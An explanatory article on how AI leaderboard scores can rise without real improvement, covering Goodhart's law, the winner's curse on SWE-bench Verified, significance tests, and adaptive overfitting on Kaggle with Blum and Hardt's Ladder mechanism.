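# Gaming of evaluation metrics when AI systems are ranked on leaderboards

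## How a leaderboard score can rise without the system improving

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI systems by their scores. One widely read example is SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real problem reports from software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. For each report, a system receives the project's code and writes a change to it. The report counts as resolved if the project then passes a set of tests, and the system's score is the share of reports it resolves.

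A benchmark's test set is the set of tasks on which it scores systems. Developers should keep the test set out of their work because the score matters only as a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. People want to know how well a system would resolve a new report, since the 500 in the test set have already been resolved. The score also depends on the harness, the software that supplies a model with prompts and tools and collects its answers, so a leaderboard entry often represents a model and a harness together.

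*The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) distinguishes static leaderboards, which rank models on a fixed test set, from arena leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the models' answers. An arena has no answer key or fixed test set that could leak, but a developer can still tailor a model to voters' preferences.

Leaderboard rank matters because people act on it. Companies often consult leaderboards when they choose a model, and according to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), readers of the SWE-bench table use its top places to rank systems for procurement and research reporting. Investors and grant committees that cannot test the systems themselves have an obvious reason to look at the same table. Developers are likely to respond, and *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) assumes they do in a theoretical model where firms shift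 their spending between capabilities to suit the evaluation they face.

It is less clear how strong the pull is in practice. Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight computer science researchers and found that five had known little or nothing about leaderboards, while seven chose their models mainly on the recommendation of peers. Most distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide. Only the researchers in natural language processing, the field that produces many of the benchmarks, reported pressure to compare their work with the top-ranked systems. Interviews with eight junior researchers, recruited largely through one university, cannot settle the question. But the pattern is plausible and a little worrying, because the people under pressure are also those best placed to influence the scores.

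### Goodhart's law

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) recount in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that central banks in the early 1970s tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had until then kept a stable relationship with it. In most cases the relationship then broke down. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984, reprinted from a 1975 paper), Goodhart examined Britain's troubled experience with the monetary system it had adopted in 1971. His law holds that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

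The most quoted version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, she wrote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguished students from one another less and less as everyone came to expect it. The degree had been a good measure before then. A benchmark may likewise be a fair proxy when it is published and a poor one two years later, even if its tasks haven't changed.

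Neither formulation explains how the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart arises because anyone who selects for a high value of an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best player. On a leaderboard, the system in first place is probably a good one that also happened to get tasks that suited it.

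Extremal Goodhart occurs when a proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at extreme values. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Similarly, when the best systems already solve nearly every sound task on a benchmark, the remaining points may be for tasks with faulty tests, which greater skill does not help them pass.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with answer length, which may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. A developer who trains a chatbot to write longer answers may therefore win more votes in an arena without giving voters any more information.

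Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with aims of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that a reward for dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. Similarly, a leaderboard's operator wants to find out which system is best, but a developer who wants first place for the publicity might train on the published test questions.

Better design can reduce some of these effects, but Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the regressional effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the easiest to calculate.

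### Score, ability and noise

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) analysed a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified in which two of the 173 entries shared the lead at 79.2%, or 396 of 500 tasks. Another 500 tasks of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an unlimited supply of similar tasks would give. For a share p of n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is √(0.792 × 0.208 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or about 1.8 percentage points, which is equivalent to nine tasks in either direction.

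The formula treats the tasks as independent draws, but all 500 come from only 12 software repositories, and a system that does well on one problem in a repository will probably do well on others from it. The figure of 1.8 points is therefore likely to understate the uncertainty about how the system performs on software in general.

Now write M for the measured score and G for the system's true ability, both in points above or below the average system. The simplest model of a leaderboard, and the one Manheim and Garrabrant use for the regressional case, is

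M = G + noise

where the noise averages zero and has nothing to do with G. If both G and the noise follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the expected ability of a system with score M is

expected G = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction is the share of the spread in scores that comes from real differences.

Suppose the true abilities of the systems on a leaderboard have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 1.8. The variances are then 4 and 3.24, so true ability accounts for 4/7.24, or about 55%, of the variance in scores. A system that scores 5 points above the average is therefore expected to be about 2.8 points better than average, with an uncertainty of about 1.3 points. The other 2.2 points are, on average, luck, even if nobody cheated or tuned anything.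 At the top of a leaderboard, this effect is called the winner's curse, which the next section covers.

The result depends heavily on the amount of noise and how much the systems' true abilities vary. With four times as many tasks, the noise halves to 0.9 points, and the same 5-point lead reflects an expected true lead of about 4.2 points. If instead the standard deviation of true ability is only 1 point, the expected true lead is about 1.2. A benchmark of fixed size therefore becomes less reliable at identifying the best system as the systems become more alike, even if no one games it.

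In this model, a higher score still indicates a better system, but the improvement is smaller than it seems. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, asked when that stops being true. They took the same equation and made the selection increasingly strict, keeping only the top few percent by M, then the top fraction of a percent. The result depends on the tails of the noise, meaning how fast large errors become rare.

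Normal noise has thin tails, meaning that very large errors almost never happen, and stricter selection on the score M keeps raising the expected G. The correlation between M and G within the selected group falls towards zero, but so slowly that selection stays mildly useful. The result is different when the noise follows a power law, which has thick tails, and G has a maximum. As selection gets stricter, the expected G rises at first, then drops sharply to what it would have been with no selection. The correlation within the selected group turns negative along the way. The same reversal can occur when G also has thick tails, if the noise has sufficiently thicker ones. If the noise has thinner tails than G, M remains an excellent guide to G.

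When noise follows a power law, the worse of two systems can have the higher expected score once both have cleared a threshold. Suppose a score is ability plus noise, the threshold is 10, and noise above any given level averages 1.5 times that level. A system with ability 1 needs noise of at least 9 to clear the threshold, and when it does, its expected noise is 13.5 and its expected score is 14.5. A system with ability 0 needs noise of at least 10, so its expected noise and expected score are both 15. If the threshold rises to 100, the worse system clears it almost as often as the better one, so clearing it is hardly evidence of greater ability.

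The analysis so far assumed that noise and ability are unrelated. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption. For normal distributions, with abilities more spread out than errors, a link between the two changes the size of the fraction above but not the conclusion. G keeps rising while its correlation with M fades, an outcome they call benign. They also constructed a thick-tailed case in which large errors go with low ability. There, the expected G falls to its minimum as M rises, which is the strong form of the law.

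Chance in which 500 tasks are drawn produces errors with thin tails, but other discrepancies between score and ability may have heavy ones. If most developers gain nothing from the test questions and one gains 25 points because its system memorised them, the errors look much more like the dangerous, heavy-tailed case. The theorems do not carry over exactly, since the worst results need errors without an upper limit and a percentage stops at 100. They also do not establish what the tails look like on any real leaderboard, which Majka and El-Mhamdi say still has to be measured. The mathematics does give a reason to worry more about rare, large discrepancies than about frequent, small ones, because a ranking brings the large ones to the top.

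### Where the extra points come from

Chance is the only route to a higher score that requires no one to do anything. It shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

A leaderboard score can rise because a system overfits the test, meaning that it does better on the test's items than on new items of the same kind. The simplest way this happens is contamination, where the test items or close copies of them end up in the training data. This can be accidental, since developers gather much of that data from the public internet. Developers can also overfit to a test whose answers they have never seen by submitting many times and keeping whatever raises the score, which researchers call adaptive overfitting.

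A developer can test several variants of a system and publish only the one that scores highest, a practice known as best-of-N selection. Every reported score may still be an honest measurement. If twenty equally able variants had independent errors, each with a standard error of 1.8 points, the best score would on average be about 3.4 points above their shared ability. Variants of one model tested on the same tasks have much of their error in common, so the inflation on a fixed benchmark would be smaller. Private selection of this sort is at issue in the case of Meta's Llama 4, discussed in a later section.

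The remaining way to raise a score is to satisfy the metric or the grader instead of doing the task. A grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an answer is correct or better than another. Thomas and Uminsky describe essay-marking software, used in at least 22 US states when they wrote, that based its marks mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling. Computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words scored well.

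HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, asks a system to name the sentences that support its answer, and scores it partly on their overlap with sentences that human annotators marked. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers judge the output of ten systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard. The official scores correlated poorly with the human ratings, and became less informative the more they served as a target. The systems are old, and the researchers call their evidence initial. HotpotQA kept its test set private throughout, which protected the answers but did not fix the weakness in the scoring rule.

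*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a paper sceptical of AI in general, argues that as developers optimise for a benchmark, its score "increasingly measures the optimization process itself". This is true of tuning, contamination and selective reporting, but less so of gains that come from chance, and the difference matters when choosing a remedy.

### Significance tests and held-out evaluation

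A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The SWE-bench leaders score 79.2%, so a hypothetical rival at 77.2% would be ten tasks behind. If each system had been tested on its own random set of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points, and two equally able systems would differ by at least this much about 44% of the time. The lead would have to reach roughly 5 points for that probability to fall to 5%, the conventional threshold. Because real rivals are tested on the same tasks, a test that compares their results task by task can often detect smaller gaps.

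A significance test only guards against chance. A system that has memorised a third of the answers scores higher on those tasks, so its lead will pass the test. Adding more tasks from the same leaked source shrinks the standard error and makes the false lead look more secure.

The main defence against the other routes is held-out evaluation, which scores a system on tasks or judgements that played no part in building, tuning or choosing it. The same principle applies outside AI. In the 2000s England set its hospitals a target for waiting times in emergency departments, and official figures showed 90% of patients being seen within four hours. Thomas and Uminsky report that a survey of patients put the figure at 69%. Some hospitals had kept patients queuing in ambulances. The survey could reveal the gap because the hospitals were not trying to improve their results on it.

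A test set is held out only if it played no part in developing the system, and that condition is hard to meet. If a developer checks five versions of a system against a held-out set and ships the best, the developer has used the set to choose, so it is no longer held out for that system. Fresh tasks also don't correct a flawed scoring rule. A grader that rewards long words will reward them on new essays too, and only a different judge, such as a person who reads the essay, will notice the problem.

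## Chance at the top of the table: the SWE-bench Verified rankings

The highest score on a leaderboard tends to be too high even if every developer is honest and nobody has seen the test. Suppose ten equally good systems take the same benchmark. Chance raises some scores and lowers others, and the system whose score it raised most finishes first. If the ten errors are independent and normally distributed, the top score is on average 1.54 standard errors above the systems' shared true score. Near the top of SWE-bench Verified, where the standard error is about 1.8 points, that is about 2.8 points.

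This is the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest of several noisy scores to overstate the winner's true ability. Economists know it from auctions of oil leases, in which the company that most overestimates a field is likely to win it and pay too much. The bias comes from picking a score because it is the highest, since a score picked in advance on the same benchmark would be right on average.

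Leaderboard entries don't have independent errors, however, because they all attempt the same tasks. If a benchmark happens to contain easy tasks, every score goes up and no system overtakes another as a result. Only the part of the error that differs between systems can change the order. When the errors of any two systems have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess of the best of ten is

1.54 × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

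A correlation of 0.7 between the systems' errors reduces the expected overstatement of the top score from 2.8 points to about 1.5. A larger field increases it. If errors were independent, the top score among 100 equally good systems would on average be 2.5 standard errors above its true value. But most entries on a real leaderboard are well behind the leader and have almost no chance of finishing first, so the number of close rivals matters more than the total number of entries.

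### The size of the effect

*SOTA or Luck?* estimates the winner's curse for its February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified. The two leaders, tied at 79.2%, both ran Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus in different harnesses. Subtracting the estimated 0.9 points from each leaves them at 78.3%. The adjustment depends on a system's rank. It is 1.12 points for first place, but because the leaders tied, each receives the average of the adjustments for first and second place.

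New entries often take first place by less than the 0.9-point adjustment, even though it is small relative to a score of 79.2%. During 2025, the SWE-bench Verified record was broken 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks. Seven of those improvements were smaller than the estimated inflation. This comparison is rough because the 0.9-point estimate applies to the leaders of early 2026, and each record that a newcomer beat had probably benefited from luck too. Still, it suggests that many of the announced records rested on differences too small to measure reliably with 500 tasks.

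The order at the top is also uncertain. When the researchers redrew the tasks at random, the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-place entry, which had scored 78.8%, came first in 26.4%. The researchers put 13 entries in a leading tier, within which the benchmark does not settle the order.

They repeated the analysis on 14 benchmarks from five families. The adjustment for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven of the benchmarks. On 12 of them, the leading tier had more than one member. Six of the results show the range:

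| Benchmark | Content | Tasks | Entries | Adjustment for the leader (points) | Entries in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Requests in the style of real users | 988 | 63 | 0.09 | 2 |
| Tau2 Telecom | Customer service for a telecoms company | 114 | 7 | 0.18 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software problem reports | 500 | 173 | 0.90 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | The same, in several programming languages | 300 | 14 | 1.50 | 9 |
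| Tau2 Airline | Customer service for an airline | 50 | 7 | 3.07 | 5 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | Following detailed instructions | 50 | 81 | 3.86 | 19 |

The two benchmarks with adjustments above 3 points have only 50 tasks each. Tau2 Telecom is also fairly small, but its leader was far enough ahead that luck had little effect on the result.

### How the bootstrap works

Nobody knows the true abilities of the entries, so nobody can simply subtract them from the scores. The bootstrap, a standard statistical technique, gets around this by treating the benchmark's own tasks as if they were all the tasks in the world and drawing smaller benchmarks from them. Within that small world, an entry's true ability is known, because it is the entry's score on all 500 tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, the procedure in *SOTA or Luck?* runs as follows:

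1. Make a table with a row for each task and a column for each entry. Write 1 where the entry resolved the task and 0 where it did not.
2. Draw 268 rows at random, putting each row back before drawing the next, so that some tasks come up twice and others not at all. Each row carries the results of all 173 entries, which preserves the correlation between them.
3. Score and rank the entries on the drawn tasks.
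4. Take the entry in first place and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn ones. The difference is usually positive, because the entry came first partly through a favourable draw.
5. Do this 5,000 times, average the differences and multiply the average by √(268/500), or about 0.73, because a score on 268 tasks is noisier than a score on 500.

The average difference for first place is about 1.5 points, which the last step reduces to 1.12. The same calculation gives an adjustment for each of the other positions.

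Statisticians call this an m-out-of-N bootstrap because it draws m tasks from a benchmark of N, where m is smaller than N. An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks. Equally good entries get different scores on the 500 tasks by chance, and an ordinary bootstrap treats those gaps as real, so it reshuffles the top of the table too little and underestimates the inflation. A smaller draw is noisier, so the chance gaps matter less.

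If the draw is too small, though, real gaps also disappear. The researchers simulated two systems whose true abilities were 10 points apart, where the true inflation was below 0.01 points. The procedure still subtracted about 0.18 points with 268 tasks per draw, and about 0.8 with 41. No general rule gives the right draw size, so they used the number of tasks raised to the power 0.9, which is 268 for 500 tasks. Smaller draws raise the adjustment for first place on SWE-bench Verified to as much as 1.91 points. The chosen size gave the lowest adjustment of those they tried on all 14 benchmarks, so the published figures are at the cautious end.

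The same 5,000 draws also produce the rank intervals and tiers. For each entry, the researchers counted how often it finished in each position and kept the middle 80% of that distribution. The two leaders' intervals run from 1st to 6th, and the entries tied in 9th and 10th place have intervals from 5th to 21st. To form a tier, the researchers started with the leader and kept adding the next entry as long as all the intervals shared at least one position. All 13 entries in the leading tier could plausibly be 6th. The tier grows to 24 entries if the intervals keep 95% of the distribution.

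### Checks, assumptions and the number of tasks

The researchers checked the correction by splitting each benchmark's tasks at random into two halves. They ranked the entries and calculated the correction using only one half, then scored the same entries on the held-out half. Across 200 splits of each of the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score dropped by an average of 2.38 points on the held-out tasks. The correction predicted most of the drop and reduced the average error to 0.73 points.

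These numbers are larger than those for the full leaderboards because halving the number of tasks multiplies the inflation by about 1.4. On SWE-bench Verified, the drop was 1.96 points, and the correction left an error of 0.18. The correction was less accurate on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, where each half had 25 tasks. The winner's score fell by 7.8 points there, and the correction accounted for 4.6 of them.

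A simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, in which the researchers set the systems' abilities themselves, gave a similar result. The winner's score was on average 1.41 points too high before the correction and 0.21 points too high after it. The typical size of the error in a single simulated contest fell less, from 1.97 to 1.55 points. The correction removes most of the average effect of luck on the winner's score, but it does not show how lucky a particular winner was.

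The procedure assumes that the tasks are sampled independently from one population, which is doubtful for 500 tasks from 12 software repositories. As a stress test, the researchers let all the tasks from the same repository shift together. The adjustment for first place barely changed, from 1.12 to 1.16 points, but the leading tier shrank from 13 entries to four, though the smaller count is itself unreliable with so few repositories. The estimate of about one point of inflation therefore looks more reliable than the count of 13. Even in the stress test, each of the top three entries came first in about a third of the draws.

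The supporting theory also relies on the simplifying assumption that the entries fall into groups of exactly equal ability, with clear gaps between the groups. Under that assumption, the expected inflation is δ/√N, where N is the number of tasks and δ depends on how many entries compete closely and how strongly their results are correlated. Halving the inflation therefore takes four times as many tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, δ is about 25 points, so the expected inflation would be 0.5 points with about 2,500 tasks and 0.25 points with about 10,000, provided that the entries and the kind of task stay the same.

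### Testing one lead

Even with a better estimate of the leader's score, determining whether the leader is better than a particular rival requires a significance test. Here, the test compares the two systems task by task.

Take again a lead of ten tasks, or 2 points: system A resolves 396 of the 500 tasks and system B resolves 386. They agree on 450 tasks, which both resolve or both fail. Those tasks do not help to separate them. Of the other 50, A alone resolves 30 and B alone resolves 20. If the systems were equally good, each of these 50 tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The difference between the two counts would then have a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1 tasks. The observed difference is 10 tasks:

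z = (30 − 20) / √(30 + 20) ≈ 1.41

Under the normal distribution, chance produces a value at least this far from zero, in either direction, about 16% of the time (the p-value). An exact calculation with coin tosses gives about 20%. Both figures are above the conventional 5% threshold, so the lead is not significant. Significance would require a split of about 32 to 18, a lead of 2.8 points.

A p-value of 0.16 means that if two equally good systems disagreed on 50 tasks, their scores would differ by at least ten tasks about one time in six. It does not mean there is a 16% chance that the systems are equally good.

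The p-value depends on how many tasks the two systems disagree on, as well as on the size of the lead. If A had resolved every task that B resolved and ten more, its lead would still have been 2 points, but all ten disagreements would have favoured A, giving p ≈ 0.002. A reader who sees only the two totals cannot tell these cases apart.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general version that also works for partial credit. An analyst subtracts B's score from A's on each task and calculates the standard error of the average difference. It is linked to the two systems' own standard errors by

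SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × correlation)

In the example, the two systems' results have a correlation of about 0.7, so accounting for the pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 2.6 points to 1.4. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it requires no further runs of either system.

One can also calculate in advance how small a difference a benchmark can detect. If V is the variance of the task-by-task differences, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d when the number of tasks is about 7.85 × V/d². For a 3-point difference and a plausible V of 1/9, Miller calculates that 969 tasks are needed and recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. With V at about 0.1, as for A and B, 500 tasks are enough to detect a difference of 4 points. Detecting the median record increase of 0.8 points would take about 12,000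 tasks.

### Testing many leads

The 5% threshold limits false alarms when someone makes a single comparison, chosen in advance, but leaderboards and system development involve many comparisons. Suppose a developer tries 20 changes to a system, none of which helps, and tests each for improvement at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly showing no improvement. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 do so is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false success is about 64%. The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. At 0.25% per test, the chance of any false success falls to about 5%, but real improvements become harder to detect.

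The 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified form 14,878 pairs. If all the entries were equally good, about 740 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. Testing only the most striking pair does not solve this problem. Among ten equally good systems, the average gap between the first and the last is about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference between two systems, which is enough to pass an ordinary significance test.

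*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a record of experiments on small coding agents, quantifies this for a realistic screening round. When five variants no better than the baseline compete, the top scorer appears 2.4 points ahead of the baseline on average. With two variants, the average lead is 1.2 points. The leading variant therefore goes through a separate confirmation. A later section covers developers who skip that step and publish the best variant's score.

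### Related tasks and repeated runs

SWE-bench is not the only benchmark with related tasks. In the reading-comprehension benchmark DROP, 9,622 questions refer to only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions wrong at once. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for tasks that belong together:

clustered SE² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

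Here n is the number of tasks, sᵢ is the score on task i and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different tasks from the same cluster. It is large if a model tends to succeed or fail on the tasks in a cluster together, and close to zero if not. In results from Anthropic's models, accounting for clustering raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it barely changed.

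A system can also succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, at two settings for output randomness, and ran each combination ten times. The best and worst runs of each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The gap persisted even at the setting that should in theory make the output repeatable. None of these systems averaged more than about 64%, so the figures may not apply to systems at the top of the table. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) also reports that run-to-run variation differs widely between agents, with a standard deviation of 0.87 points for one agent on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 4.00 points for another on 100 tasks from the related SWE-bench Pro.

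When a system makes one attempt at each task, the 1.8 points already include this variation, because they cover both the choice of tasks and the luck of each attempt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these two parts data noise and prediction noise. Repeated attempts reduce only the prediction noise. In an example from Miller, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the tasks, a second attempt at every task cuts the variance by a third, and more attempts can cut it by at most two thirds in total.

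Whether run-to-run noise or the choice of repositories matters depends on the claim. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* reports an experiment in which a new version of an agent beat the old one by 4.1 points on 128 tasks from 19 repositories. That gain was 2.9 standard deviations of run-to-run noise alone, so the new version was very probably better on those 128 tasks. When the analysis allowed for the choice of repositories, p was 0.04, above the test's limit of 0.025, so the result did not yet show that the gain would carry over to other software, which is what a buyer would want to know.

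### Do developers report the uncertainty?

Miller observed in 2024 that papers printed the highest score in bold without necessarily testing it for statistical significance, and that question-and-answer benchmarks largely lacked error bars. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models did include confidence intervals, but those for reading comprehension were probably too narrow because they ignored clustering among questions. Chatbot Arena also published intervals.

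*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Benchmark designers wrote those papers, and the developers who announce new models may do better or worse. Bjarnason and colleagues write that a single run per task has become standard in research papers, model releases and leaderboards, but they give no count. A developer can still publish a standard error from a single run, using only the record of which tasks the system passed.

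Repeated runs of coding agents are expensive, but paired tests and rank intervals cost almost nothing once task results are public, so cost is a poor reason to leave them out. The audit in *SOTA or Luck?* used task results that the benchmarks had already released and needed no new model runs.

### Secret tests and significant leads

Keeping a test secret can stop developers from training on its tasks, but it does not remove the winner's curse. The scores still contain chance errors, so the luckiest of several close rivals still ranks first. This would happen even if each developer submitted one system, once, to a test that nobody had seen. The effect would be larger on a secret test than on a public one if the secret test had fewer tasks.

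Scoring the winner again on new tasks helps, provided the organisers publish the second result whatever it is. The second score is right on average because it played no part in choosing the winner. If the organisers instead rank everyone on the new tasks and announce a new winner, they reintroduce the bias by selecting again.

A statistically significant lead also may not be a real gain. An ordinary significance test accounts for the chance involved in sampling the tasks but ignores most other differences between two measurements. In a 2018 study recounted in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), Reimers and Gurevych compared one score from each of two identical systems and found "significant" differences in up to 26% of comparisons, where 5% would be expected.

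The computers that run the test can also produce a lead. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that infrastructure set-up alone can move scores on coding benchmarks by several points, sometimes more than the gap between leading models. An unofficial copy gives a gap of 6 points between the most and least generously equipped set-ups on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at the command line. That gap was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), but it was not evidence that one model was better than another. Leaked solutions and faulty tests, both of which have affected SWE-bench, can likewise produce statistically significant leads.

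Even a real lead tends to be overestimated when it passes a significance test. Suppose A's true lead over B is 1 point and the standard error of the difference is 1.4. A measured lead must be about 2.8 points or more to count as significant, and A has roughly a 10% chance of getting one. If the developer announces that result, the announced lead will be at least about 2.8 times the true one.

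## Learning the test from its scores: Kaggle competitions and the Ladder mechanism

Luck inflates the top score even if every developer submits only once, and repeated submissions add the problem of adaptive overfitting. The best evidence on this comes from machine learning competitions, because their organisers score every submission twice.

### Public and private scores

Kaggle, a website that has hosted such competitions since 2010, gives entrants a training set with answers and a test set without them. Entrants build a model on the training set and submit its answers to all the test items. Kaggle divides those items into a public part and a private part, normally at random, and entrants are not supposed to know which part an item belongs to. In a competition on predicting the quality of photos, for example, 3,600 items were public and 8,400 were private.

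While the competition runs, a public leaderboard ranks entrants by their best score on the public items. Kaggle holds back the private scores until the deadline and then uses them to decide the winner. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) says the split is meant to protect against overfitting to the public leaderboard. Kaggle also limits how often entrants can submit.

A high public score wins no money, but some entrants may still want one. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) mentions two motives: scaring off rivals before they make a final submission, and working out the public answers to train on them.

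### How scores give away answers

Suppose the public part consists of 5,000 yes/no questions, and an entrant knows nothing about the subject. The entrant could submit random answers, then change one answer at a time and see whether the score goes up. About 500 submissions would reveal about 500 answers, and guessing the rest would give a score of about 55%.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a more efficient method, which they call the boosting attack. A slightly stronger version goes like this:

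1. Submit 500 sets of random answers. Each scores about 50%, with chance typically moving the score by 0.7 points in either direction.
2. Keep the sets that score 50% or more. In the others, flip every answer, so that a score of 49.4% becomes 50.6%.
3. For each question, take the answer that most of the 500 sets now give, and submit the result.

After the second step, the sets score about 50.56% on average, barely better than guessing. Voting adds up these small advantages. On a typical question, about 252.8 of the 500 sets have the right answer, compared with 250 under guessing. That number varies by about 11 from question to question, so the right answer wins the vote about 60% of the time.

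The entrant therefore scores about 60% on the public questions but still about 50% on the private questions, because the public scores contained no information about the private ones.

Little of this gain comes from the winner's curse, since the best of the 500 random sets would score only about 52.1%. A significance test would not reveal the problem, because 60% is 14 standard errors above 50%. The test assumes that the answers were chosen independently of earlier scores on the same questions, but here they were chosen using those scores.

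Blum and Hardt's own version discards the sets that score below half instead of flipping them, which would give about 57% in this example. They simulated it with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of them public. The public score rose with the number of submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at about 50%. Reporting scores less precisely offers limited protection. They prove that the attack still works if each reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, where n is the number of public items. For 5,000 items that is 1.4 percentage points, a much larger error than Kaggle introduced by rounding scores to five decimal places.

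### Why adaptive submissions are worse

If an entrant fixes all k submissions before seeing any score, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the damage. With probability 1 − δ, every one of the k public scores is within

√(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

of the submission's true accuracy. The error grows like √((log k)/n), which is very slow. When later submissions depend on earlier scores, it can grow like √(k/n). In the flipping version of the attack, the public score exceeds 50% by roughly √(k/n)/π, as long as k is well below n. The following figures are for 5,000 public questions, with δ set at 5%.

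| Submissions | Error limit if all are fixed in advance (points) | Inflation from the voting attack (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 500 | 3.1 | 10.0 |
| 5,000 | 3.5 | 28.8 |
| 50,000 | 3.8 | 49.4 |

The first limit fails in the adaptive case because it counts only the submissions actually made. The entrant's only adaptive submission, the final vote, depends on which of the 500 scores fall below half, so there are 2⁵⁰⁰ possible patterns of flips, each leading to its own set of final answers. Among so many sets, some are bound to fit the public questions well by accident, and the entrant uses the scores to find one. Replacing k with 2⁵⁰⁰ in the formula gives a limit of about 19 points, which is above the 10 points that the attack achieves.

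An organiser can therefore keep a leaderboard accurate by reducing the number of different feedback histories an entrant could receive. But Blum and Hardt cite proofs that, under a standard assumption about which computations are hard, no efficient method can score every submission accurately once there are many more than n² adaptive submissions. The Ladder avoids this limit by giving a weaker guarantee.

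### How the Ladder works

The Ladder is a rule for deciding what to show an entrant. It aims only to keep the displayed score close to the true accuracy of the entrant's best submission so far. It works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a margin, for example 1 point, and sets the displayed score to zero.
2. The entrant submits answers, and the organiser calculates their public score without showing it.
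3. If this score beats the displayed score by more than the margin, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of the margin and displays it.
4. If not, the displayed score stays the same.

If the displayed score is 70%, submissions that score 40% and 70.8% both leave it unchanged, so the entrant cannot tell them apart. A submission that scores 71.3% raises the displayed score to 71%.

This gives the boosting attack little information. If an entrant submitted 500 random sets of answers to 5,000 questions, the displayed score would typically rise to 51% or 52% and then stop changing. The entrant would know that two or three sets were above average, but not which of the others to flip.

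With a margin of η, the displayed score can rise only about 1/η times, however many submissions the entrant makes. A list of when the rises occurred and the new scores fully describes what the entrant has seen. With a margin of 5 points and a million submissions, there are fewer than 2⁵⁸⁰ possible lists, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible histories if the entrant learns whether each submission scored above or below 50%.

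Blum and Hardt turn this count into a guarantee. With a suitable margin, the error of the displayed score is very likely to be at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The cube root comes from a compromise between a wide margin, which makes the displayed score coarse, and a narrow one, which reveals more about the test set. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √((log k)/n), even for submissions fixed in advance. They leave open which of the two rates is the best possible.

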